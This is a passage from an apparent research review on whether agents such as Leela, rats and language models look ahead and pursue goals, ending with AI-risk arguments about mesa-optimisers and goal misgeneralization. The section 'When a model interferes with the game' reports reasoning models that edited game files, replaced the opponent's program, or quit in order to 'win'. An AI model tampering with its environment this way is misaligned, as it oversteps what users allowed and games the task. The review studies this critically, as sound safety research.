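Fewer of the stronger players chose the familiar mate over the shorter one. Even so, other experts who looked at both solutions underestimated its effect. They guessed that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter mate, but none did.

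Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar mate lowered players' performance by about 600 rating points, because masters who could see it did about as well as class B players who couldn't. The estimate is rough because the groups were small, and the candidate masters and class C players being compared both scored zero. But a second experiment, with four more typical positions, gave a similar estimate. In one of them, a familiar knight check won material while a queen sacrifice forced mate. Grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92 per cent of the time, masters 69 per cent and candidate masters 35 per cent.

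Players who missed the shorter mate in the first experiment may have stopped looking too soon. They typically spent only 8 or 9 seconds looking for it after spotting the smothered mate. Once the bishop blocked the smothered mate, masters needed 44 seconds on average to find the shorter one, and candidate masters needed 120. Bilalić and colleagues reject lack of effort as an explanation, because successful players had searched no longer than those who failed. But a player who needs two minutes to find a move will rarely find it in eight seconds, even without a distraction.

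### Looking in the wrong place

Eye movements suggest that lack of time wasn't the whole problem. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded where candidate masters looked while they searched. Players who had found the smothered mate said they were looking for something better, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in that mate.

Two of the researchers describe the players' reactions in Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*. All five players settled on the smothered mate. When they learned that the position had a shorter mate, one player replied, "No, it is impossible," and insisted it must be a different problem.

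The first idea can keep interfering after it stops working. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report that players who had seen the version with two solutions took 78 seconds to find the shorter mate in the blocked version, compared with 37 seconds for players of similar strength who had not seen the two-solution version.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 novices. In one position, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. These players kept looking at the same corner of the board, while the experts who found the best move gradually shifted their gaze elsewhere.

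In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. In one, a smothered mate failed because a bishop guarded f7, much like the mate in two with Black's queen on b7. No expert played the familiar move in any of the three, and most novices avoided it too. People are evidently much better at rejecting a familiar move that fails than at looking beyond one that works. But this comparison depends on very few positions, and the familiar move was good in only one of them.

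Sheridan and Reingold also warn that looking time is ambiguous. Experts who had found the best move often glanced back at the familiar corner, apparently to work out how their move would affect the pieces there. So a player may look at a square without considering the familiar move.

Strong players who find the better move may not find it mainly by calculating. In the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, grandmasters and international masters saw the best move immediately half the time, compared with 9 per cent for candidate masters. The researchers think the strongest players know the rarer pattern better and need only a short calculation to check it. A conflict position can therefore end up testing one pattern against another.

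### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues found a similar conflict inside Leela. They studied the same network as in the previous section and tested which move it would choose if it had to stop after each of its 15 layers.

To read a move from a middle layer, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero. They kept the steps that rescale the activity between layers, then passed the result to the network's usual output stage, which turned it into a probability for each move. This method, the *logit lens*, comes from research on language models. It involves no extra training, which could push the middle layers' answers towards the final one.

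The researchers then entered each layer's top-ranked moves in a tournament. They number the layers from 0 to 14.

| Move read after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 (full network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly at first, changes little between layers 5 and 11, and then climbs by more than 1,100 rating points in the last three layers. The climb begins at layer 12, which contains the attention head that carries information about the third ply. This is consistent with look-ahead playing an important role, but other abilities may develop in the same layers. The ratings also probably understate what the middle layers have computed, because the output stage was trained to use only the last layer.

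Until about layer 12, Leela's ranking of the moves bears little resemblance to its final ranking, so the later layers do more than strengthen an early favourite.

### Solved and then lost

Leela's policy network solved 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Some of its failures were puzzles that an earlier layer had solved, which Sandmann and colleagues call *forgotten puzzles*. Their figures imply about 450 of these, roughly two-fifths of all the failures.

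In one example, Black can win by giving up a rook on g4. Leela gave this move a probability of 88 per cent at layer 10 and 61 per cent at layer 13, but only 12 per cent in the final output. The final output gave a higher probability to a rook check on f1, which Stockfish evaluated as about equal. Yet Leela's own value network gave Black a 98 per cent chance of winning after the sacrifice and less than 1 per cent after the check.

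This was typical. In 97 per cent of a larger set of forgotten puzzles, the value network rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

However, with so many layers to choose from, an earlier one might rank the solution first by luck. The chance is higher because the early layers rank captures highly, and most of the solutions are captures or checks. In the rook example, the winning move already ranked first at layer 4, long before the layers with the clearest signs of look-ahead.

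Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 forgotten puzzles, chosen with nearly the same filters. They kept only puzzles in which Leela found the rest of the winning line once someone had made the first move for it. The main results resembled those for solved puzzles:

- Patching the landing square of the third ply had an unusually large effect on the correct move's probability.
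- Removing the single connection from that square to the first move's landing square, in the same layer-12 head, lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles.
- A probe found the third ply with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

The effects of patching and of removing the connection were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability. These results describe the set as a whole, so they don't show that look-ahead found the solution in every puzzle. But they make it very unlikely that forgotten puzzles are simply the ones where look-ahead fails.

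In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, the final point at which information moves between squares. It lost its lead in the layer's remaining step, which processes each square separately.

### A preference for safety

About 87 per cent of the solutions to the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, but Leela chose a quiet move instead in 68 per cent of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play, meaning cautious chess that protects the king and avoids threats.

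To measure this preference, they used scores from an older version of Stockfish for concepts such as king safety. For a concept *c*, the preference at layer ℓ is

Δ*c*<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) [*c*(*s*′) − *c*(*s*)].

Here π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, *s* is the current position, and *s*′ is the position after the move. The sum covers all legal moves. Suppose a layer gives 70 per cent to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30 per cent to one that lowers it by 20. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

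The researchers then tried to weaken the preference by *steering*, which means adding a fixed signal to the network's activity. They used 10,000 ordinary positions to find the direction that most increased Leela's response to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activity on every square in the opposite direction. The most effective shift was at layer 13 and was half as large as the typical activity there.

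With this one setting, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting. On the general set, its solve rate rose from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent. It solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random pushes helped much less.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than uncover solutions Leela had already found. Making Leela more aggressive should help even where it hasn't worked anything out, since puzzles reward sacrifices.

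Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety concepts were just stand-ins for captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts more closely tied to these moves tended to work better, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than those ties predicted. When the researchers steered as early as layer 2, about three-quarters of the improvement in the recovered forgotten puzzles appeared only in the final layer, as one would expect if steering mainly weakens a late override.

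The exact mechanism remains unknown. Stockfish's concepts may not match the ones Leela uses, and they describe a position only one move ahead. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks, but the researchers ran the look-ahead tests and the steering on only one network.

### Was the training to blame?

Leela's policy learns to copy a search's visit counts, so its training might have rewarded the cautious move in these puzzles too. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's self-play training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle.

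On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. Training would therefore have pushed Leela toward the correct move if these positions had come up, but most of them probably never did. The mistake seems to come from a habit that worked well in the positions Leela trained on.

They also ran the full engine with different amounts of search. One version used the policy from the last layer, as usual, and the other used the policy from layer 13. The table shows how often each version played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles.

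| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from the last layer (%) | 0 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Policy from layer 13 (%) | 43.7 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 |

The zero follows from the definition of a forgotten puzzle, which is one that the last layer gets wrong. Even a small search corrects most of these mistakes, but the last layer makes the correct move harder to find. The last layer helps on the puzzles that Leela normally solves. Without it, the engine found only 76.7 per cent of the correct moves when it searched a single position. Removing the last layer would be a bad way to correct excessive caution, because the layer adds almost 600 rating points.

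### Two ways for a habit to win

In both cases, a usually helpful habit prevents a better move, but at different stages. The chess experts' first idea kept their attention on the wrong squares, so they probably never worked out the shorter mate. In many forgotten puzzles, Leela has apparently already processed the winning line, but its preference for safety then leads it to play a different move.

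People can fail in the second way too. Bilalić and colleagues gave twelve players a position in which a familiar warning sign made a standard plan look bad, although other changes had made it good again. Only four players, all grandmasters, chose the plan. Most of the others mentioned it but rejected it. De Groot's expert, who kept returning to the winning capture but then retreated his bishop, may be a similar case.

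An agent can therefore look ahead, find the right move, and still play a wrong one. A researcher who saw only Leela's moves in the forgotten puzzles would underestimate its look-ahead, and one who saw only the probe results would wrongly expect it to play the sacrifice.

This complicates "causally used", the second of the four grades in the previous section. In one forgotten mate in two, removing the connection from the third ply's landing square lowered the mating move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The future move clearly influenced Leela's output, but Leela would have played a different move with or without the connection. Researchers should report separately whether look-ahead affects a move's probability and whether it determines which move is played.

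### Building conflict positions for other agents

Leela tends to play cautiously, whereas the chess experts tended to choose a spectacular sacrifice. An experimenter therefore has to find out what an agent usually does before designing problems in which that habit leads to the wrong move. Each problem needs several versions that differ as little as possible, ideally by the position of one piece.

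| Version | Habitual move | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Best | Whether the agent has the habit |
| Mild conflict | Good, but not best | Whether a satisfactory move hides a better one |
| Sharp conflict | Loses | Whether the agent checks what the habit leads to |
| Habit blocked | Unavailable | Whether the agent can find the better move at all |

The test should also include positions where sacrificing is wrong and positions where refusing to sacrifice is wrong. If every conflict rewards a sacrifice, a reckless agent will look like a good planner. The mate in two avoids this because the queen sacrifice wins when Black's queen is on b2 and loses when it is on b7, so an agent that always or never sacrifices will fail one of the two versions. To catch an agent that has only learned to check which piece guards f7, the experimenter should add unusual boards and refutations at different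 depths.

The same design works outside chess. Suppose a coding agent usually fixes a failed test by editing the function named in the error message. In the conflict version, another part of the program relies on that function, so the edit causes a worse failure two steps later. In the agreement version, nothing else relies on the function, and in the blocked version, the agent isn't allowed to edit it. The agent must be able to read all the relevant code in every version, because otherwise it couldn't foresee the problem.

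If the agent follows its habit, the experimenter can repeat the problem and allow it more computation. If the agent then switches to the better action in the conflict version but keeps the habitual one in the agreement version, it can probably work out the difference when it has enough computation. If the extra computation changes nothing, the experimenter would have to examine the agent's internal computation to learn whether it never found the better action or found it and chose something else.

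## Does looking ahead show that an agent is pursuing a goal?

In all the chess experiments, researchers assume that the player wants to win. They use Elo ratings, puzzle scores and centipawn loss to grade moves by how well they serve that aim, then study how the player found those moves. They don't ask whether the player has a goal at all, which is reasonable with grandmasters but riskier with neural networks.

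Mészáros and colleagues trained their network to predict Stockfish's preferred move. Working out what follows a move helps with that prediction whether or not the network is trying to win. Suppose someone instead trains a network to predict beginners' moves. To predict that a beginner will fall into a trap, the network might look ahead to work out the trap, estimate that a beginner would miss it, and output the blunder that loses the game.

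An agent is *goal-directed* if it chooses actions because of the outcome it expects from them, so that its choice changes when the outcome's value changes. Psychologists have tested animals for this since the early 1980s by making a reward unappealing and checking whether the animal still works for it.

### Spoiling the reward

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then taught half the rats to dislike the earned food and the other half to dislike the free food. They did this by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, after they ate the food (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Finally, they let the rats press the lever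 again, but no food came out.

The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less. They couldn't have learned this during the test, because pressing produced nothing. Illness alone can't explain it either, since both groups had developed an equally strong dislike of some food. The rats must have remembered which food the lever produced and taken its new value into account. An animal that presses purely from habit, because pressing produced food before, would keep pressing as much as usual. This test is called *outcome devaluation*.

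Practice can turn goal-directed behaviour into habit. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, moderately trained animals respond to devaluation but heavily trained ones don't. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions stayed goal-directed even after extensive training.

An animal can also fail the test without acting from habit. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to earn a sugar solution by performing two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the sugar had made them ill, the rats did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test did less of the first action too. Balleine and colleagues think a rat has to taste the sugar again to learn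 that it has become unpleasant. Until then, the rat may still be working for a reward it wrongly expects to enjoy.

They also think the drop in the second action came from a simpler conditioned reaction close to the reward. A change in behaviour after devaluation is therefore good evidence of a goal only if the experimenter can rule out such reactions.

### One rare transition

Devaluation usually gives one result per animal. The *two-step task* continually changes the value of outcomes, so a single person can provide hundreds of choices. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*.

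On each trial, the player chooses between two symbols, A and B. Suppose A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, while B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and each symbol's chance of paying money drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning which ones are most likely to pay.

Suppose the player picks A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, picks a symbol there and wins. A *model-free* learner repeats whatever led to a reward, so it becomes more likely to pick A again. A *model-based* learner uses its knowledge of where each choice leads. The win makes the blue screen more attractive, so it becomes more likely to pick B, which leads there more often.

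If every symbol had seemed to pay half the time, A and B would both have been worth 0.5. Suppose the win raises the player's estimate for the blue symbol to 0.7. The new values are

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64.

The model-based learner therefore switches to B after winning with A. If the player had lost and the estimate had fallen to 0.3, A would be worth 0.44 and B 0.36, so this learner would stay with A. The model-free learner would stay with A after the win and switch to B after the loss. The two learners agree after a common transition, so only their choices after rare transitions distinguish them.

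Daw and colleagues tested 17 people for about 200 trials each and found a mixture of both strategies. In their fitted model, the median weight was 39 per cent on model-based values and 61 per cent on model-free ones.

The two-step task tests planning more than goals, since model-free and model-based learners both pursue the money. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed by simulation in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that some model-free strategies can look model-based in the task. The task can also miss planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no sign of model-based planning in it among brain-damaged patients or controls, although four-in-a-row showed that the patients searched less deeply.

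Neural networks can produce the model-based pattern too. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) found it in a network trained with a model-free method, and *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found it in the language model GPT-3. But a network that has practised the task could learn to switch after a rare win without looking ahead. GPT-3's training data may also have included descriptions of the task, which was already well known.

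### Same board, different aim

The chess counterpart of outcome devaluation keeps the board and changes what counts as success. Antichess changes the aim to losing all your pieces, but it also changes other rules. In Lichess' *Antichess*, players must capture whenever they can, and the king is an ordinary piece. ICGA's *Losing Chess Information* shows that rule sets also differ over what happens when a player has no legal move. A model might therefore play Antichess badly because of these other rules, not because it fails to pursue the new goal.

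A cleaner test would keep the normal rules and change only White's aim, from checkmating Black to losing every piece except the king. Checkmate would then count as a failure because it ends the game too early. Under this aim, the mate in two from the first section gives the following predictions.

| White's aim | Black's queen on b2 | Black's queen on b7 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmate Black | Give up the queen on g8, then mate with the knight on f7 | Don't give up the queen on g8 |
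| Lose every piece except the king | Give up the queen on g8, then avoid the mate | Give up the queen on g8, then the knight on f7 |

With Black's queen on b2, the queen sacrifice suits both a player who wants to win and one who wants to lose pieces, so only White's next move shows whether White wants to mate. With Black's queen on b7, the two aims call for different first moves. The sacrifice is a blunder for a player who wants to win, but ideal for one who wants to lose pieces, because Black is forced to capture the queen and then the knight.

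Forced captures matter because losing is often too easy. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), losing points was the easiest goal for game-playing agents to learn, and even agents that had learned almost nothing were good at it. A player can lose material by moving at random if the opponent takes every free piece. The test therefore needs positions where only a precise sequence of moves loses material, or an opponent who refuses free pieces.

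### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations could account for a network that plays ordinary chess well. It may recognise patterns, it may look ahead but evaluate the results by a standard fixed during training, or it may be a goal-directed planner that looks ahead and evaluates the results by its current aim.

| Explanation | Told of the new aim, before retraining | After a little retraining |
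|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | Keeps making its old moves | Improves mainly in positions like the new examples |
| Look-ahead with a fixed standard | Keeps making its old moves, although probes still find the right future moves | Improves quickly, even in quite different positions |
| Goal-directed planning | Changes its moves at once | Has little left to learn |

The middle row predicts fast learning because the network can already work out where moves lead and needs only a new way to judge the results. But retraining may also teach a shortcut, such as putting pieces where the opponent can take them, so researchers should include positions where the shortcut fails. They should also compare the network with one trained for the new aim from the start. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) made a similar comparison across games,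 including a version of the board game Hex with the objective reversed.

Telling the network about the new goal is harder, because Leela's input describes only a chess position. All three explanations therefore predict that Leela, like a rat that hasn't yet tasted the spoiled food, will keep making the same moves until it is retrained. If it did, that would show only that the network can't represent the new goal.

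Even a program that searches explicitly can fail when the objective changes. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) argues that search methods should adjust to new objectives better than networks trained for a single one, but they can do so only if someone can change the objective they search for. Stockfish can't play Horde, the variant in which the network of Mészáros and colleagues came last, because the aim of checkmate is built into the program. Stockfish certainly plans, so failing a changed-objective test doesn't rule out planning.

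Language models are easier to test because a researcher can state the aim in words. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) gave a model examples of players maximising their own reward, then asked it to maximise "daxity", an invented word for the difference between a player's reward and the opponent's. The model could adapt without retraining, which is good evidence that a language model can use a new objective. It doesn't show whether the model has any goal when nobody gives it one.

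### Measuring goal-directedness

Instead of changing the objective, researchers can ask how well a proposed goal explains what an agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start with a *utility function*, *U*, which gives each outcome a value. For a single choice among *n* actions, their measure is

MEG<sub>*U*</sub> = max<sub>β</sub> E[log π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

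where π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of *a* in *s*).

Here π<sub>β</sub> is a model agent that tends to choose actions with high expected utility. The number β controls how strongly it does so, and a β of zero gives random choices. The formula uses the β that best predicts the real agent's actions and measures how much better this prediction is than guessing. E is the average over the real agent's actions. For a series of choices, the formula adds up the terms.

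In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model agent does the same, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well.

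The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions, but that goal doesn't explain its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about things the actions affect, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

For chess, the more serious problem is that the measure is based only on behaviour. A network that has memorised a strong player's moves could score highly for pursuing a win, since that goal predicts its moves well. A high score in ordinary games therefore can't distinguish memorisation from pursuit of a goal, though changing the objective could.

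#### Does a model try its best?

A weak agent may fail at a goal despite trying hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one experiment, models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, and a model measures well enough to build one of 18 cm. If it builds one of 17.25 cm, it has gained 2.25 cm out of a possible 3 cm over random choices, so its score is 2.25 / 3 = 0.75.

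Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Encouragement such as "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before and include no reasoning models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method also can't detect any goal other than the one in the prompt.

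#### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in a maze with a locked door. The model always picked up the key and nearly always took the shortest route. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its moves off the best route were towards the key.

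This is close to a devaluation test. The drop from 100 to 17 per cent suggests that the model collected the key mostly because it was useful. The remaining attraction to the key looks more like a habit, which Arghal and colleagues suspect comes from training text in which keys usually help players progress.

They also used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the maze. On average, 58 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. Such a move may be a sensible attempt, based on a mistaken belief about the maze, to reach the goal. But the model had only four directions to choose from, so some wrong moves would be right on the reconstructed map by chance.

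#### Stated goals and actions

Asking a model about its preferences is less reliable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between language models' preferences and what the models act to obtain. The gap was consistent across a range of recent models, though the study left out the most advanced ones because of their cost.

*Technical Report* (2025), a study of how agents drift away from assigned goals, found that agents' statements about their goals generally did match their behaviour. The two results are compatible because a model may accurately report an assigned task and still not act on a preference that nobody asked it to pursue.

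### When a model interferes with the game

In 2025, researchers found that some reasoning models told to win at chess interfered with the game instead of trying to outplay their opponent. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe. One model planned to replace the opponent's program with a version that made no moves. Another, told not to lose, worked out that every move would lose, and then quit.

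These models may have been pursuing victory as a goal. They abandoned the usual means and found another way to win, which a system that only recognised good chess moves wouldn't do. Or they may have been following the prompt. Someone had told them to win and given them access to the files, so they may have treated editing the files as part of the puzzle. The prompt's wording clearly matters, since some of the tic-tac-toe sabotage came from a condition labelled "evil".

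These interpretations overlap, because a model can take its goal from the prompt and still plan how to achieve it. The disagreement is about whether the model would keep trying to win if the prompt gave it no reason to. Researchers can test this by changing the instructions while keeping the opponent and the files the same.

A model told to lose to a strong opponent has no need to tamper, so if it edits the files anyway, it is probably reacting to the opportunity rather than pursuing a result. If it tampers only when told to win, it is probably doing so in order to win. Telling the model to play fairly, even if that means losing, would test whether it had simply taken the original prompt as permission. If it still tampered, that would be much stronger evidence that it was pursuing victory against the user's wishes.

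### Description or internal state?

Part of this dispute is about what a goal is. MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On this view, if assuming that Leela wants to win predicts its moves well, we can reasonably say that it wants to win, however the network works inside.

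Many animal researchers require more before they call behavior goal-directed. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes goal-directed actions as those an animal performs with a representation of the goal in memory, and habits as those it performs without one. Before the food is devalued, goal-directed and habitual rats both press the lever, and "it wants food" predicts their behavior equally well, although only the goal-directed rats are pressing to get the food.

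Dennett's view can account for this difference if predictions must also hold in new conditions. "It wants food" then stops predicting the habitual rat's behaviour as soon as the food is spoiled. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that true goals may be the ones that still predict behaviour when circumstances change. The two views therefore often lead to the same experiments. They differ most when an experimenter can't create the relevant circumstances and has to look inside the system.

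An internal representation has to guide an agent's choices to count as a goal, so an internal evaluation isn't enough to show that the agent is pursuing one. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value network usually favoured the correct move, but its policy still chose another.

Researchers could test this by devaluing an outcome inside the network. In the mate in two, they would change the activity that marks the result as good for White without altering the representation of the knight move to f7. If the network then stopped preferring the queen sacrifice, its choice would depend on the value of the outcome as well as on the predicted moves. Finding the right activity may be difficult. When Arghal and colleagues tried to change their model's representation of the goal square's location, its actions changed only if they replaced activity in every layer at once.

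## Why does the difference matter for AI risk?

A chess network that pursues the wrong goal only loses games. An AI agent that writes software or operates computers can do more damage, and the damage may depend on whether it plans. The usual argument for this has four steps:

1. A system that plans can find effective actions in situations it never met in training.
2. Its goal may differ from the one its developers intended, because both goals earned the same reward in training.
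3. When a new situation brings the two goals into conflict, the system uses its skill to pursue the wrong one.
4. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour later.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument most fully. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that perform well. If training produces a network that itself plans, that network is a second optimiser, called a *mesa-optimiser*. Something can produce good results without being an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that.

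### Would training produce a planner?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour planning. Training can polish a separate habit for each situation, or it can build a general ability to search, which the network then uses wherever it finds itself. They model the choice as

*x*\* = arg max<sub>*x*</sub> [(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*].

*P* is the total effort available in training, and *N* is the number of situations. The network itself puts effort *x* into each situation, and building that ability takes effort *f*(*x*). The unit of effort is the bit, and each bit halves the remaining options.

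Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and building a search ability that adds 10 bits in every situation uses 500 of them. With five situations, a system that relies only on habits has 200 bits for each, while a planner has 100 + 10 = 110. With 100 situations, the habit-based system has only 10 bits for each, while the planner has 5 + 10 = 15. The planner does better once there are more than 50 situations.

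In the model, every situation needs a completely different policy, which isn't true of chess. The smothered mate turns up in many positions, so a network can learn it once and reuse it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also guessed that a network that plays chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Evidence from Leela's network supports this guess only in part, because the network looks ahead in some puzzles but nobody has shown that it compares lines.

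They also expected memory to favour learned planning, because it lets a network save intermediate results. They expected limits on computing time to discourage it. The evidence so far fits both predictions, since it is clearest for planning in the Sokoban networks, which have a memory, and less certain in Leela, which has no memory and a fixed amount of computation. But two kinds of network are too few to test the predictions, and plans may be easier to find in Sokoban.

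Even a network that plans might not have a stable goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

### Competence at the wrong thing

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the wrong-goal problem with an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second goal would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

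*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

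In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests. The language model in the previous section that kept picking up a useless key may have had a similar habit.

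A low score alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, because the agent may just be unable to handle the new level. Researchers can check by also scoring it on the goal they suspect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this for the key game by counting the keys an agent carried. No test level had more than three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably overvaluing keys.

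More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the developers knew to separate the coin from the end of the level, and developers of a general-purpose agent may not know what they need to separate.

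None of these experiments shows that the agents planned. Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour, and a network could reach the end of a level by recognising each obstacle and making the usual move. Their results support the claim that an agent can remain skilled while pursuing the wrong goal, but they also suggest that it can do this without planning.

The CoinRun agent's goal was also hard to identify by examining its internals. The part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to assign high value to a location. A researcher who looked only at the estimates would have misjudged what the agent would do.

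### Is a wrong goal predictable?

A planner may be easier to predict than a collection of habits, because one goal can explain many actions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how orderly learned goals are. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most agents learned two such goals in succession. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first.

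Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose, but their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young used the Elo method to score each object from three-quarters of the pairs. In 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Guessing would be right about half the time.

An agent's choices also depended on its whole training history. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't include them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agents valued it more and learned less about new features. Brown and Young built a simple model of these effects that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The mazes are tiny, so it's unclear how well this would work for a language model, but the experiments show that an agent can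 have the wrong goal without behaving erratically.

Knowing a system's goal makes it easier to predict the result than the method. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a club player without being able to predict its moves. The reasoning models that interfered with their chess games had been told to win, but no one could have predicted from that instruction alone that they would edit the game files.

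### What a passed test is worth

Developers first have to find out what the goal is, and ordinary tests may not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels that are always right. It may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would say about it. These predictions differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

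Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model learned to predict the engineer. A thousand right answers on ordinary code leave that chance at 20 per cent, because either version of the model would have given them. Now suppose the developer tries a deceptive bug that the engineer-predicting version would catch only 10 per cent of the time and the other version always would. One right answer lowers the chance to

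0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.4 per cent.

A single test in which the two goals lead to different behaviour gives more evidence about which goal a system has than a thousand tests in which they lead to the same behaviour. All of this applies to pattern recognisers as well as planners, so test results can be weak evidence that a system has the right goal whether or not it plans.

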